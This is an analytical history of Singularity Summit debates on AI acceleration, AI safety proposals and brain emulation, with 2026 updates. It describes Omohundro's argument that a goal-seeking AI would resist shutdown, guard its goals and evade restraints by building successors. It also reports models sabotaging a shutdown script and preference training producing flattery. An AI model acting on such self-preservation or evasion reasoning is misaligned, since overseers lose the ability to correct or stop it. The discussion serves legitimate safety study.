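Brooks did not address the issue he had just raised. Leonardo's machines needed soldiers to work them, and soldiers can refuse. A robot that selects its own targets removes that check, so the question does have something to do with AI. The precedent is also weaker than he made it sound. The bans on biological weapons are in a separate protocol of 1925 and the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Compliance with a ban on autonomous targeting would be even harder to check, since a robot that waits for a person's order and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Governments held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014, began formal talks in 2017 and had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

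### Norvig's evidence against acceleration

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and coauthor of the standard AI textbook, spoke on the Sunday. Singularity News' *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) reports that he too called the Singularity "a period, not a point". He said he was used to forecasting improvements of 1% or 2%, whereas AGI forecasts assumed jumps of 100% or more.

He searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous" and found that claims of a breakthrough looked much the same from 1968 onwards. He took this as a sign that nothing major was imminent. According to Bailey, he also pointed out that global GDP had grown at a steady 1.6% a year over the past century, and that average life expectancy showed the same steady trend.

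The search is the weakest of these. Researchers nearly always describe their work as new, so the phrase would be about as common in a revolution as in a decade of slow progress. Five years after the talk, neural networks overtook the older methods of recognising images. The blog page *2 Day Workshop on Rule Based Expert Systems* (2008) reprints an interview about the summit in which Norvig was more cautious. He compared looking for the Singularity to watching a seismograph. He saw no signals yet, he said, but earthquakes sometimes come as a surprise.

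Norvig was probably quoting GDP growth per person, which standard historical estimates put at about 1.6% a year for the twentieth century. Total world output grew by about 3% a year, but this correction doesn't hurt his case. The period he chose matters more, because growth must have been far slower for most of history and then sped up. If income per person had always grown at 1.6% a year, the average in 2000, roughly $6,000 in the prices those estimates use, would have been about $2 a year in 1500, too little to live on. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson described the past as a series of abrupt jumps from one growth rate to a much higher one, and thought another might be close. A century of steady growth fits his account as well as it fits Norvig's, because it may be the stretch between two jumps.

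Life expectancy is Norvig's best evidence. In the longest-lived countries, it has risen linearly since the mid-nineteenth century, by about three months per year. For Kurzweil's forecast to come true, that gain would have had to quadruple to about a year per year.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil appeared that afternoon by video link. According to Bailey, he answered that he was generally talking about information technology when he projected accelerating progress, and that GDP figures do not capture how much better products have become. Bailey's report illustrates the second point with an Apple II computer, which cost $2,275 in 1977 (about $7,800 in 2007 money), and a new iMac, which cost $1,149. The prices may be Bailey's own example.

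Official figures do miss some improvements in products, but that doesn't show that growth is accelerating. American statisticians had been adjusting computer prices for quality since the 1980s, so the figures already counted much of the gain from Apple II to iMac. For other products, the error was larger than zero but not necessarily growing. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, a little over half of it because of new and better products. If the error is the same every year, correcting it raises steady growth of 1.6% to a higher but still steady rate. Kurzweil's argument requires the error to grow. Some economic historians think it does, though nobody has shown that it grows fast enough to hide the kind of acceleration he described.

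The first part is a fair clarification, and it concedes most of Norvig's point. *Singularity review repost* (2012), on the blog Crooked Timber, illustrates the contrast well. Anyone can download shelves of books from around the world in minutes, but a printed book sent overseas travels no faster than it did a century ago unless the buyer pays as much again for air freight.

A small calculation shows how both men could be right. Suppose one sector's output doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year, while the rest of the economy grows 1.6% a year. Suppose also that the sector's prices fall as fast as its output rises, so its share of spending stays constant. The economy's growth rate is then the average of the two rates, weighted by those shares. If the sector takes 1% of spending, it adds 0.41 percentage points and the rest adds 1.58, for a total of 2.0%.

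| Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy per year | Size of the economy after 20 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 21.5% | 49 |

In every row but the first, the fast sector's own output is 1,024 times larger after twenty years. If the sector's share is 1%, this growth hardly affects the rest of the economy. The effect depends on how much of the economy the fast sector can take over, and a sector whose products keep getting cheaper can easily end up with a smaller share.

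For faster computers to transform the world as Kurzweil predicted, they would also have to take over work in other sectors. That would require artificial intelligence, which his curve for computing power doesn't guarantee. Norvig made this objection in the interview, saying that nobody can treat a certain number of transistors as equivalent to a certain number of neurons. He did agree with Kurzweil in expecting a soft takeoff.

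### The dispute in 2026

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they measured progress on an index that combines many test scores. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

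METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

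Yudkowsky's chain reaction gives one way to interpret the 1.9 figure. Suppose people supply a steady stream of improvements, and each improvement leads to *k* more. Progress then runs at 1/(1 − *k*) times the pace people would manage alone. If AI caused the whole speed-up, 1.9 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.47, and the range from 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to values from 0.09 to 0.66. All are below 1, the point at which the chain would sustain itself. But the formula assumes that *k* is constant. If *k* rises as the models improve, the speed-up will grow. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the figure as part of such a rise, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year off. One measurement cannot show whether *k* is constant or rising.

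The kind of evidence Norvig used looks much as it did in 2007. American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average since the 1940s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing. Quarterly figures vary too much for a single quarter to show a trend.

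The revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate at the time of *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). The economy still barely moves, as in the table's second row. But two more years of eightfold growth would take AI revenue from 0.1% of all spending to about 6%, so either its growth will slow sharply or its effect will become visible in total spending.

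Brooks expects gradual change. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that people confuse four speeds. Hype can spread within months, but research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Even software typically needs twenty years or more to reach mass use, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy took over fifty years of large-scale deployment. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had made the same mistake.

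His history is sound, but in all of it people deployed the technology, and they did so slowly. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that machines would do that work too. METR's finding comes from a software company using its own product, the setting where the delays he describes are shortest. The finding also goes against the order of events in his keynote, since AI has begun to speed up AI research while brain implants are still medical devices that few people have.

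### Brooks's own record

Brooks is unusual among the speakers in publicly reviewing his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He labelled the most distant "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. By his count in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, only 19 were still open by mid-2026.

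Brooks has been right about robotaxis, which he said would not reach fifty large American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, was in five in 2025. He was wrong that space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches.

Brooks's record deserves some caution, because "no earlier than" predictions come true whenever nothing happens, and he scores his predictions himself. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. He also says they are built on the same kind of neural networks, with many more layers, so it is generous to call them "beyond" deep learning. He has become firmer on the question that divided the 2007 summit. Asked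 later when computers would be as capable as the brain, he changed the question to when they would be recognisably as intelligent and conscious as people. Afflictor quotes his answer, "Not in our lifetimes, not even in Ray Kurzweil's lifetime". Adding consciousness made the forecast much harder to test, since a machine could do all of a researcher's work and it could still be unclear whether it was conscious.

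Brooks's most hopeful forecast at the 2007 summit was that ageing populations would bring a boom in personal robots to care for the old, funded by investors and governments. In 2018 he wrote that a robot able to help an old person with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would come no earlier than 2028. In mid-2026 he reported that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks, and that he had been "way too optimistic" in expecting anyone to fund the basic research.

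## 2007: How could a superintelligent machine be made safe?

If machines changed as gradually as Brooks expected, people would have time to notice a dangerous one and correct it. Other speakers at the 2007 summit didn't count on that. They proposed choosing a machine's goals carefully, giving it a conscience, opening its code to inspection, licensing it and raising it like a child.

### Omohundro's four drives

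Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran a company called Self-Aware Systems that was trying to build a self-improving AI, a program that understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that such a machine would be predictable, even though the people who understood one version might not understand the next. He said self-improvement would turn any such machine, whatever its initial design, into something very like the rational agent of economics textbooks, which economists already had the mathematics to describe.

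The argument starts from the fact that everything a machine does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro called any flaw that wastes these resources, by the machine's own standards, a vulnerability. His example was a traveller who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so would drive round the loop for ever. Beliefs can be faulty in the same way. Suppose a gambler thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. He would consider $6 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the horse wins, and for another that pays $10 if it loses. A bookmaker who sells him both takes $12 and pays out $10 whatever the horse does.

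Animals keep many flaws like these because evolution removes only the ones that leave them with fewer offspring. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper for hours every day for a month. A self-improving machine could look for such traps and repair itself before it met them.

John von Neumann, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and several later theorists worked out what an agent without these flaws must be like. It behaves as if it had a utility function U, which scores possible futures, and a set of probabilities P, which encodes its beliefs. For each action *a*, it adds up the scores of the possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how likely each one is:

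EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro's example was a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. He argued that four subgoals would help this machine and almost any other agent, whatever its final goal. He called them drives because an agent will follow them unless its goals give it a reason not to.

The first drive is efficiency, or getting more from the same resources. In Omohundro (2007), *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, given the next month, he considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. The split is best when a little more memory would speed up both programs equally, because otherwise moving some from one to the other would be a gain. He applied the same rule to the sizes of a heart and a pair of lungs, and to which memories are worth keeping. He expected efficiency to push a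 machine towards parts built atom by atom and forms of computing that waste almost no energy.

The second drive is self-preservation. A chess machine wins no more games once its owner switches it off. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will turn it off today. Its expected score is then 500. If it can cut that chance to 10% by diverting effort that would have won it 100 games, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 900, or 810. So it will resist its owner, though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. It will also guard its utility function, because a machine with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. Omohundro expected it to lock copies of the function away in safe places.

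The third drive is acquisition. With more matter and energy, the machine can build more computers and win more games. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," Omohundro said, because most resources are in space. The last drive is creativity, the search for new ways to raise utility, and he hoped that music, love and poetry might come out of it. He feared that the other three drives would produce an AI that acted, from a human point of view, like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), his paper behind the talk, lists "imperialism" among the likely results.

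The argument that a goal-maximising agent would have these drives is hard to fault, but the earlier claim that any AI would become such an agent is weaker. The traveller wastes fuel only if he doesn't enjoy driving, and the theorem doesn't specify what an agent ought to enjoy. A program also needs goals to have a reason to repair itself, so one that answers a question and stops might never start making repairs.

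The strength of the drives also depends on the goal. A machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible always gains from another computer. A machine whose goal is to win a single game, and which is already 99.9% sure of winning, can improve its chances by at most a tenth of a percentage point by getting a spaceship, so quite a small penalty for harming people would outweigh the gain. Omohundro considered goals with built-in limits and thought the machine would always have some incentive to get more. That is probably true, but a slight incentive is much easier to counteract than an overwhelming one.

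Some direct evidence came in 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. In some runs they did so after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This looks like Omohundro's second drive, self-preservation, on a very small scale. But training that rewards finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour even if the model never reasons about its survival.

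He proposed choosing the utility function carefully before the machine was built. He compared the task to making a wish to a genie and to drafting the US Constitution. He wanted people who were not technologists to help choose the values, and he admired Bhutan for measuring national happiness. At Stanford he explained why restraints added later would not work. A machine barred from changing itself could build a separate system with the improved design, hire outsiders to act for it, or run improved code without changing its own source code.

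### Voss's optimism

Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., spoke straight after Omohundro, and the two then took questions together. According to Bailey, Voss talked about cheaper and safer products and an end to poverty in developing countries. He asked the audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 scientists with doctorates, working round the clock on ageing. He also imagined giving everybody a very smart assistant that would help them make good moral choices. Bailey wondered whether anyone could ignore the "suggestions" of an assistant that clever.

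Omohundro's argument does not rule out these benefits. An AI whose goal was to defeat ageing might well do the work of all those scientists, but by his reasoning the same AI would also resist being turned off and try to acquire every laboratory on Earth.

Voss said that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". By 2017, no such AI existed or seemed close. If he had been right, people would have had very little time to agree on the values that Omohundro wanted to build into these machines.

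### Hall's case for a conscience

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have three built-in laws. They may not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey people unless that breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that breaks either of the others. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who had just published *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, proposed a revision. Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007), written the same day, is the fullest account of his proposal.

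Hall's first objection was that real AIs would be software and, unlike Asimov's robots, would improve themselves. Bailey explains that a machine with access to its own source code could therefore change the rules. Hall's second objection was that nobody can write good rules for situations they can't foresee. He asked the audience to imagine Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon nearly four thousand years ago, drafting laws to cover the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron.

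Bailey found that Hammurabi's rule 265 makes a herdsman who gives false figures for the natural increase of a flock repay the owner ten times the loss. It's a good retort, but it tends to support Hall. To apply the rule to Enron, whose managers hid debts in partnerships, someone has to understand its purpose well enough to see that they committed the same wrong as a herdsman lying about the size of a flock. That understanding is roughly what Hall meant by a conscience, which he said people had long known how to produce by raising children.

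Moral theories can fail in the same way as laws. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), the transcript of another talk that weekend, the sociologist James Hughes said that about 90% of people would press a button to divert a train from five children towards one, but about 90% would refuse to push a fat man off a bridge to stop the same train. A computer that simply minimised deaths would push him, and Hughes said he would not want to stand next to it on a bridge. He also did not want a machine that never lied.

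Hall proposed replacement laws of his own. The first told a robot to "understand as much as possible". Hall based it on Socrates's view that knowledge is the only good and ignorance the only evil. He added that a robot should understand one kind of evolution in particular, because morals come from it. The blogger heard "mimetic" and explained it through Aristotle's theory of imitation. Hall more likely said "memetic", meaning the evolution of ideas, since Bailey reports that he recommended the motto "Ideas should compete; bodies should cooperate". Hall's last law was the Boy Scout Law, which calls for thrift, cheerfulness and a good turn every day.

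The appeal to Socrates is the weakest part of the proposal. Omohundro's chess machine could understand ethics perfectly and use that knowledge to win more games. Understanding as much as possible is also the kind of unlimited goal that would lead a machine to seek more computers.

### Raising an AI like a child

Two other speakers wanted to raise an AI like a child, though mainly to get a machine that could learn at all. One of them, the IBM engineer Sam Adams, described a project called Joshua Blue, which Bailey reports was aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old. *More on the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) contains detailed notes.

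Adams argued that the only known way to reach human-level intelligence was the way people had reached it. A child's mind, he said, needs both superstition and forgetfulness. It has to note that two things happened together before it knows whether one caused the other. Corwin gives the example of a person who presses a button and sees a light come on. The mind then has to drop the patterns that turn out to be false, as a growing brain prunes its connections. IBM had put the project on hold, and Adams wanted to wait for better hardware and more realistic virtual worlds.

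Goertzel planned to release AI babies and pets into online worlds such as Second Life, where players would enjoy teaching them. Bailey asked what would happen if one of these babies became superintelligent while it still had "the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy".

A remark by Hughes is a better argument against the method. His family had looked after a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt any communication with it, although by his figure it shared 60% of his DNA. He meant that AIs would be more alien than most people at the summit assumed. His example also shows that a kind home is not enough. Upbringing works on children because evolution gave them brains that learn from parents, and a machine would have that capacity only if somebody built it in. Adams himself pointed out that a mind running far faster than ours would experience the world in ways we can't imagine.

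Corwin doubted that even people share as much experience as he supposed. As a child she noticed every small detail around her, down to the holes in the telephone receiver, and adults kept telling her she lacked common sense.

The language models of 2026 are better placed than the gecko, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tries to improve their behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude that come close to testing Hall's idea. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits, as Hall would have predicted for a machine that had only learned rules. However, in December 2026 Anthropic's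 interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### Open source and the corporation

Hall's second law was that a robot should be open source, so that anyone could inspect its motives. He compared AIs to corporations. Bailey reports that Hall credited Robin Hanson with the observation that modern corporations are superhuman psychopaths, and that we already live with them and are not all dead. One thing that restrains them is the legal requirement to open their books to outside auditors. According to Singularity News, Hall called money the emotion of corporations, so an audit reveals what motivates them. He also predicted that by 2050 most corporations would be run by their own information systems, with "make a profit" as the first law. Bailey thought the comparison also applied to governments, and that the more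 secretive ones are more likely to commit atrocities.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and no corporation is so much cleverer than its regulators that they can't follow what it is doing. Audits can also fail. One of the world's largest accounting firms audited Enron, Hall's own example, and approved its accounts for years. Most of a modern AI consists of billions of numbers set by a training process. Publishing them lets anybody run the system, but nobody can yet read its motives from them as an accountant reads a balance sheet.

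The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* describes another drawback of openness. If everyone can use the latest design, the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances. However, openness also prevents anyone from gaining too much power by being the only one to have the design. Which matters more depends on the speed of takeoff. If progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, a careless user does limited harm and a monopoly is the bigger worry. But one careless user may be enough to cause a disaster if a machine can go very quickly from below human level to far above it.

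The Singularity Institute, which expected a fast takeoff, leaned toward the opposite view from Hall's. *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, by a member of its staff, said that much of the institute's technical research agenda should stay secret.

Auditing does not require publishing, however, and lawmakers have begun to adopt the auditing half of Hall's idea. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law lets outsiders examine the companies but not see inside the machines, which is what Hall wanted.

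### Hughes's programme for governments

Hughes was executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, and wanted the subject to reach mainstream politics. He rejected the idea that "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" were going to solve the world's problems. As a sociologist, he also thought superhuman intelligence was already familiar. Organisations have memories, intentions and boundaries, he said, though they might only be as bright as a squalling baby or a cockroach.

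Hughes worried less about a designed superintelligence than about software that might evolve a will of its own on the internet, so he first proposed ways to detect it. The Storm worm, a program that took over personal computers and used them to send spam, was getting heavy news coverage that week. Hughes put the number of infected machines at up to two million, Bailey at more than 50 million, and Omohundro, the following month, at between one million and a hundred million. Hughes was troubled that when researchers tried to examine the worm, the network of infected computers flooded theirs with traffic. A security expert told reporters that he had never seen an automated response like it.

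Hughes wanted governments and security firms to extend their defences against computer viruses to cover self-willed software. He had found almost nobody in the field thinking about this. He saw a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restrict trade in arms and in certain software and computers. But he thought a police force for AIs would probably need AIs of its own, and people might control those only about as well as a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield.

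His second proposal was to enhance human beings so that they could compete, which Vinge had called intelligence amplification. Hughes liked it because we know roughly how people think and some of them are already friendly. He expected drugs or other treatments to reduce violence and lack of empathy as well as raise intelligence. He said believers in a hard takeoff would roll their eyes and tell him that an AI would make itself a god in three and a half seconds. He replied that in that case people should be discussing how to prevent it. His reply is fair, but he was conceding that enhancement would come too late in a hard takeoff, which the people he was arguing with thought likely.

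The third proposal was licensing. Drivers need a licence to show that they know what they are doing and are not sociopaths, and he thought anyone using an AI as dangerous as a car should need one too. According to the talk's abstract, the machines themselves would also need licences for capacities as dangerous as weapons or motor vehicles. He suggested that only governments should own the AI equivalent of a bomb, as with nuclear weapons, and that the world might need to ban some kinds altogether. He added that there might be situations in which delaying the Singularity was better than being dead.

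Bailey objected that governments can be psychopaths too, and not very smart ones, so he didn't trust them with sole ownership. He also argued that nobody could permanently stop real psychopaths from building AIs in secret. He concluded that people should hope the Singularity Institute built a friendly one first. His second objection has weakened as the largest systems have become harder to hide. But theft is also a problem, because anyone who steals a copy of an AI has the whole system, whereas a government can lock up a warhead.

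American states have so far preferred disclosure to licensing. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York will require such reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. These duties apply to the companies that build the systems, whereas Hughes wanted to test whoever held the power, human or machine.

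### Friendly AI and the ancient Greeks

Hughes thought Friendly AI was a good project but suspected it would mainly teach us how to make friendly human beings. He doubted that a machine would stay friendly. "Motivations can drift," he said, and machines would be able to edit theirs. He illustrated this with a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill any of its human guests, then makes an excuse to leave and rewrites the entry.

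One answer comes from Omohundro's argument that a rational machine would guard its goals. Yudkowsky has often illustrated the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. The answer works for a finished rational agent, but not while people are still building and retraining the system, because each adjustment changes its goals. It also covers only deliberate changes to the goals. The robot in the cartoon keeps its oath to the letter, but the meaning of a word in the oath changes.

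Hughes also objected on moral grounds that a machine built always to put human interests before its own might be a sentient mind in shackles. If we may do that to robots, he asked, why not re-educate every racist by force?

Yudkowsky gave the next talk, "The Challenge of Friendly AI". His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) had already argued that an AI's psychology would differ from ours in ways its designers could choose. At the summit, Bailey reports, he illustrated how badly they might choose by asking the audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks would have built into an AI. In Bailey's account, such a machine would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

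The example makes Omohundro's second drive look worse. If a superintelligent machine defends its goals against every change, the first people to build one will make their moral mistakes permanent, without knowing which of their beliefs are wrong. People also came to reject slavery through drift, which Hughes feared.

Yudkowsky's own solution, in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was to give the AI a procedure instead of a list of values. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act only where those wishes agreed. The Greek case suggests that this might work. Aristotle defended slavery, but he was answering Greeks who already held that it was contrary to nature, so a machine that extended the argument fairly could have reached their conclusion. Somebody still has to decide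 what counts as knowing more or growing wiser, though, and a Spartan and an Athenian would have decided differently.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought that only a provably friendly design would be safe enough. Goertzel, though connected with the Institute, disagreed. According to his reconstruction of their reasoning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an advanced AI without such a design would probably undergo a hard takeoff and would probably not care about human values, because the great majority of possible minds don't. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises, but he rejected the premises.

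The weekend ended with a dialogue between Kurzweil and the speakers Hughes, Yudkowsky and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Peterson had spoken on open-source security, and Hughes, in his talk, credited her with warning against a top-down solution that people would come to dislike. Bailey records mostly forecasts from Kurzweil, much like those of 2006. Of the other three, Hughes was closest to Kurzweil. Both expected people to keep pace with machines by enhancing themselves, though Hughes thought people would have to push for this, while Kurzweil thought the trend was already heading there.

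### The open problems of 2011

Four years later, at the New York summit, Yudkowsky moved the discussion from values to mathematics in a talk called "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence". *Official videos from the Singularity Summit*, an online discussion of the recordings, quotes several of the problems he listed and one reader's doubts about them.

One item was a theory of logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory deals with facts about the world, such as which horse will win, and assumes that the agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Logic fixes every digit of pi, so the theory gives each candidate for a digit a probability of either 0 or 1, even at a position no computer has ever reached. But anybody who had to bet on that digit would sensibly give each of the ten candidates one chance in ten.

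A self-improving machine would face the same difficulty whenever it considered a new version of its own code. The text of the code determines what it will do, but the machine can't work all of that out in advance. The reader objected that this was only part of the general problem of maximising utility, which is true, though a machine could hardly maximise anything without solving it. In 2016 researchers at MIRI published logical induction, a method that solves the problem in principle but is far too slow to use.

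Another item was to find a better way to combine causal and mathematical reasoning. For example, an AI might have to choose whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself or betray it, without communicating with the copy.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy betrays |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cooperates | 3 points | 0 points |
| The AI betrays | 5 points | 1 point |

The AI earns more by betraying, whatever the copy does, and its choice can't cause the copy's choice. If both reason about causes, they therefore betray, and each gets 1 point. But the two run the same program on the same input, so they are mathematically certain to choose alike, and if they cooperate, each gets 3 points.

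The reader thought an ordinary utility maximiser would already cooperate with a copy of itself, because it would compare how well it should expect to do given each choice. But this rule fails in other cases. Suppose that smoking were harmless, and that a single gene caused both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Choosing to smoke would then be evidence that you had the gene, so an agent that followed the rule would abstain, even though abstaining would do nothing to prevent the cancer. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that would take account of the link between two copies of a program but ignore the link between smoking and the gene. The case of the copies matters in practice because anyone can duplicate software.

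The item closest to the 2007 debate asked how to derive a utility function from a realistic model of how a person makes decisions. The reader replied that economists already do this with revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. The method works for people who choose consistently, but people often don't, like the traveller driving in circles between Palo Alto and Berkeley. It also can't tell a wish from a mistake. If a chess player blunders away her queen, an observer can know that she didn't want to lose it only by assuming in advance that she wanted to win.

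Progress on the list was slow. At a meeting two years after the talk, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he still needed to describe a number of open problems, perhaps writing the first draft on Facebook. Logical uncertainty, decision theory and the specification of values all reappear as headings in MIRI's later research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein.

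The companies that build AI went ahead without the theory. They train their models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, which is a form of revealed preference. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to flatter.

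## 2008 and 2010: two debates on whether the brain can be copied

In San Jose on 25 October 2008, Kurzweil defended the part of his forecast that relied on reverse-engineering the brain. His opponent, John Horgan, who wrote *The End of Science*, doubted that neuroscience was anywhere near ready for that. Glenn Zorpette, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, moderated. That June the magazine had published a special report on the Singularity "in all its loopy glory", as Zorpette put it in the magazine's *Waiting for the Rapture*, and Horgan had written the report's article on consciousness.

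The technologist David Wood and the journalist Wendy Grossman were in the audience and wrote brief, useful accounts of the exchange, Wood on his blog and Grossman in the Guardian. Horgan gives his side at greater length in his article.

"Copying the brain" can mean two things. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into software closely enough that the software works as that brain does. Reverse-engineering, as Kurzweil used the word, means learning the general principles by which brains work and building them into a machine. He wanted to use reverse-engineering to reach human-level AI by 2029, and emulation to let people upload themselves later. Many objections to emulation don't apply to reverse-engineering.

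### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by taking the computation needed to imitate one part of it and scaling that up to the whole brain. One such estimate, from Moravec, used the retina, which detects edges and motion. A program that does the same job needs about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, so it should need roughly 10^14. Similar estimates based on hearing and on the cerebellum, which helps control movement, gave up to 10^15, and Kurzweil settled on 10^16 to be safe.

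Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, gave a simpler calculation of the same number, though he didn't believe it. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each handles about ten electrical pulses, or spikes, per second. If every spike at every synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^16 operations per second.

Kurzweil then took the date from his curves of computing power per dollar. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations a second, his cautious estimate, by about 2020. A $700 graphics card released that year performed about 3 × 10^13, so $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13, which was less than half his lowest estimate and about 1/230 of his cautious one. Closing the larger gap would take about eight doublings. That is eight years at his rate of one doubling a year, or twenty at the rate graphics cards had actually been improving, one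 every two and a half years.

Expensive machines reached 10^16 calculations per second sooner. Horgan had accepted that supercomputers would probably pass that speed within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Neither machine could think, because the software was still missing. Kurzweil expected brain scanners to help supply it. He expected their resolution to double every year until tiny robots could map a living brain from the inside in the late 2020s.

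At the same summit, Dharmendra Modha of IBM described a brain simulation his group had run on a supercomputer. It had 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses in eight terabytes of memory, about the scale of a rat's cortex, according to Grossman (2008) in *Will machines outsmart man?*. That works out to 18 bytes per synapse, enough for a few numbers recording its strength and timing. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, reports that the simulation ran at a tenth of real speed and that Modha expected to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018. But Modha also wrote that every simulation was a kind of "cartoon" and that biological realism was not his aim. In 2012 IBM ran a simulation with more than 10^14 synapses, about 1,500 times slower than real time. It matched the human brain in size but not in wiring, and it could do nothing that a person can.

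### Horgan's flat lines and the neural code

On stage Horgan listed fields where progress had been flat instead of exponential: nuclear fusion, ending infectious disease, Richard Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. He also told believers in the Singularity that their rhetoric was religious and could damage the standing of science. Kurzweil replied, much as he had to Norvig the year before, that his curves described information technology, but he added that medicine was now becoming an information science too. He showed the charts from his book, extended from about 2002 to 2007. Wood, who had sometimes thought Kurzweil overstated his case, found him clear and restrained this time.

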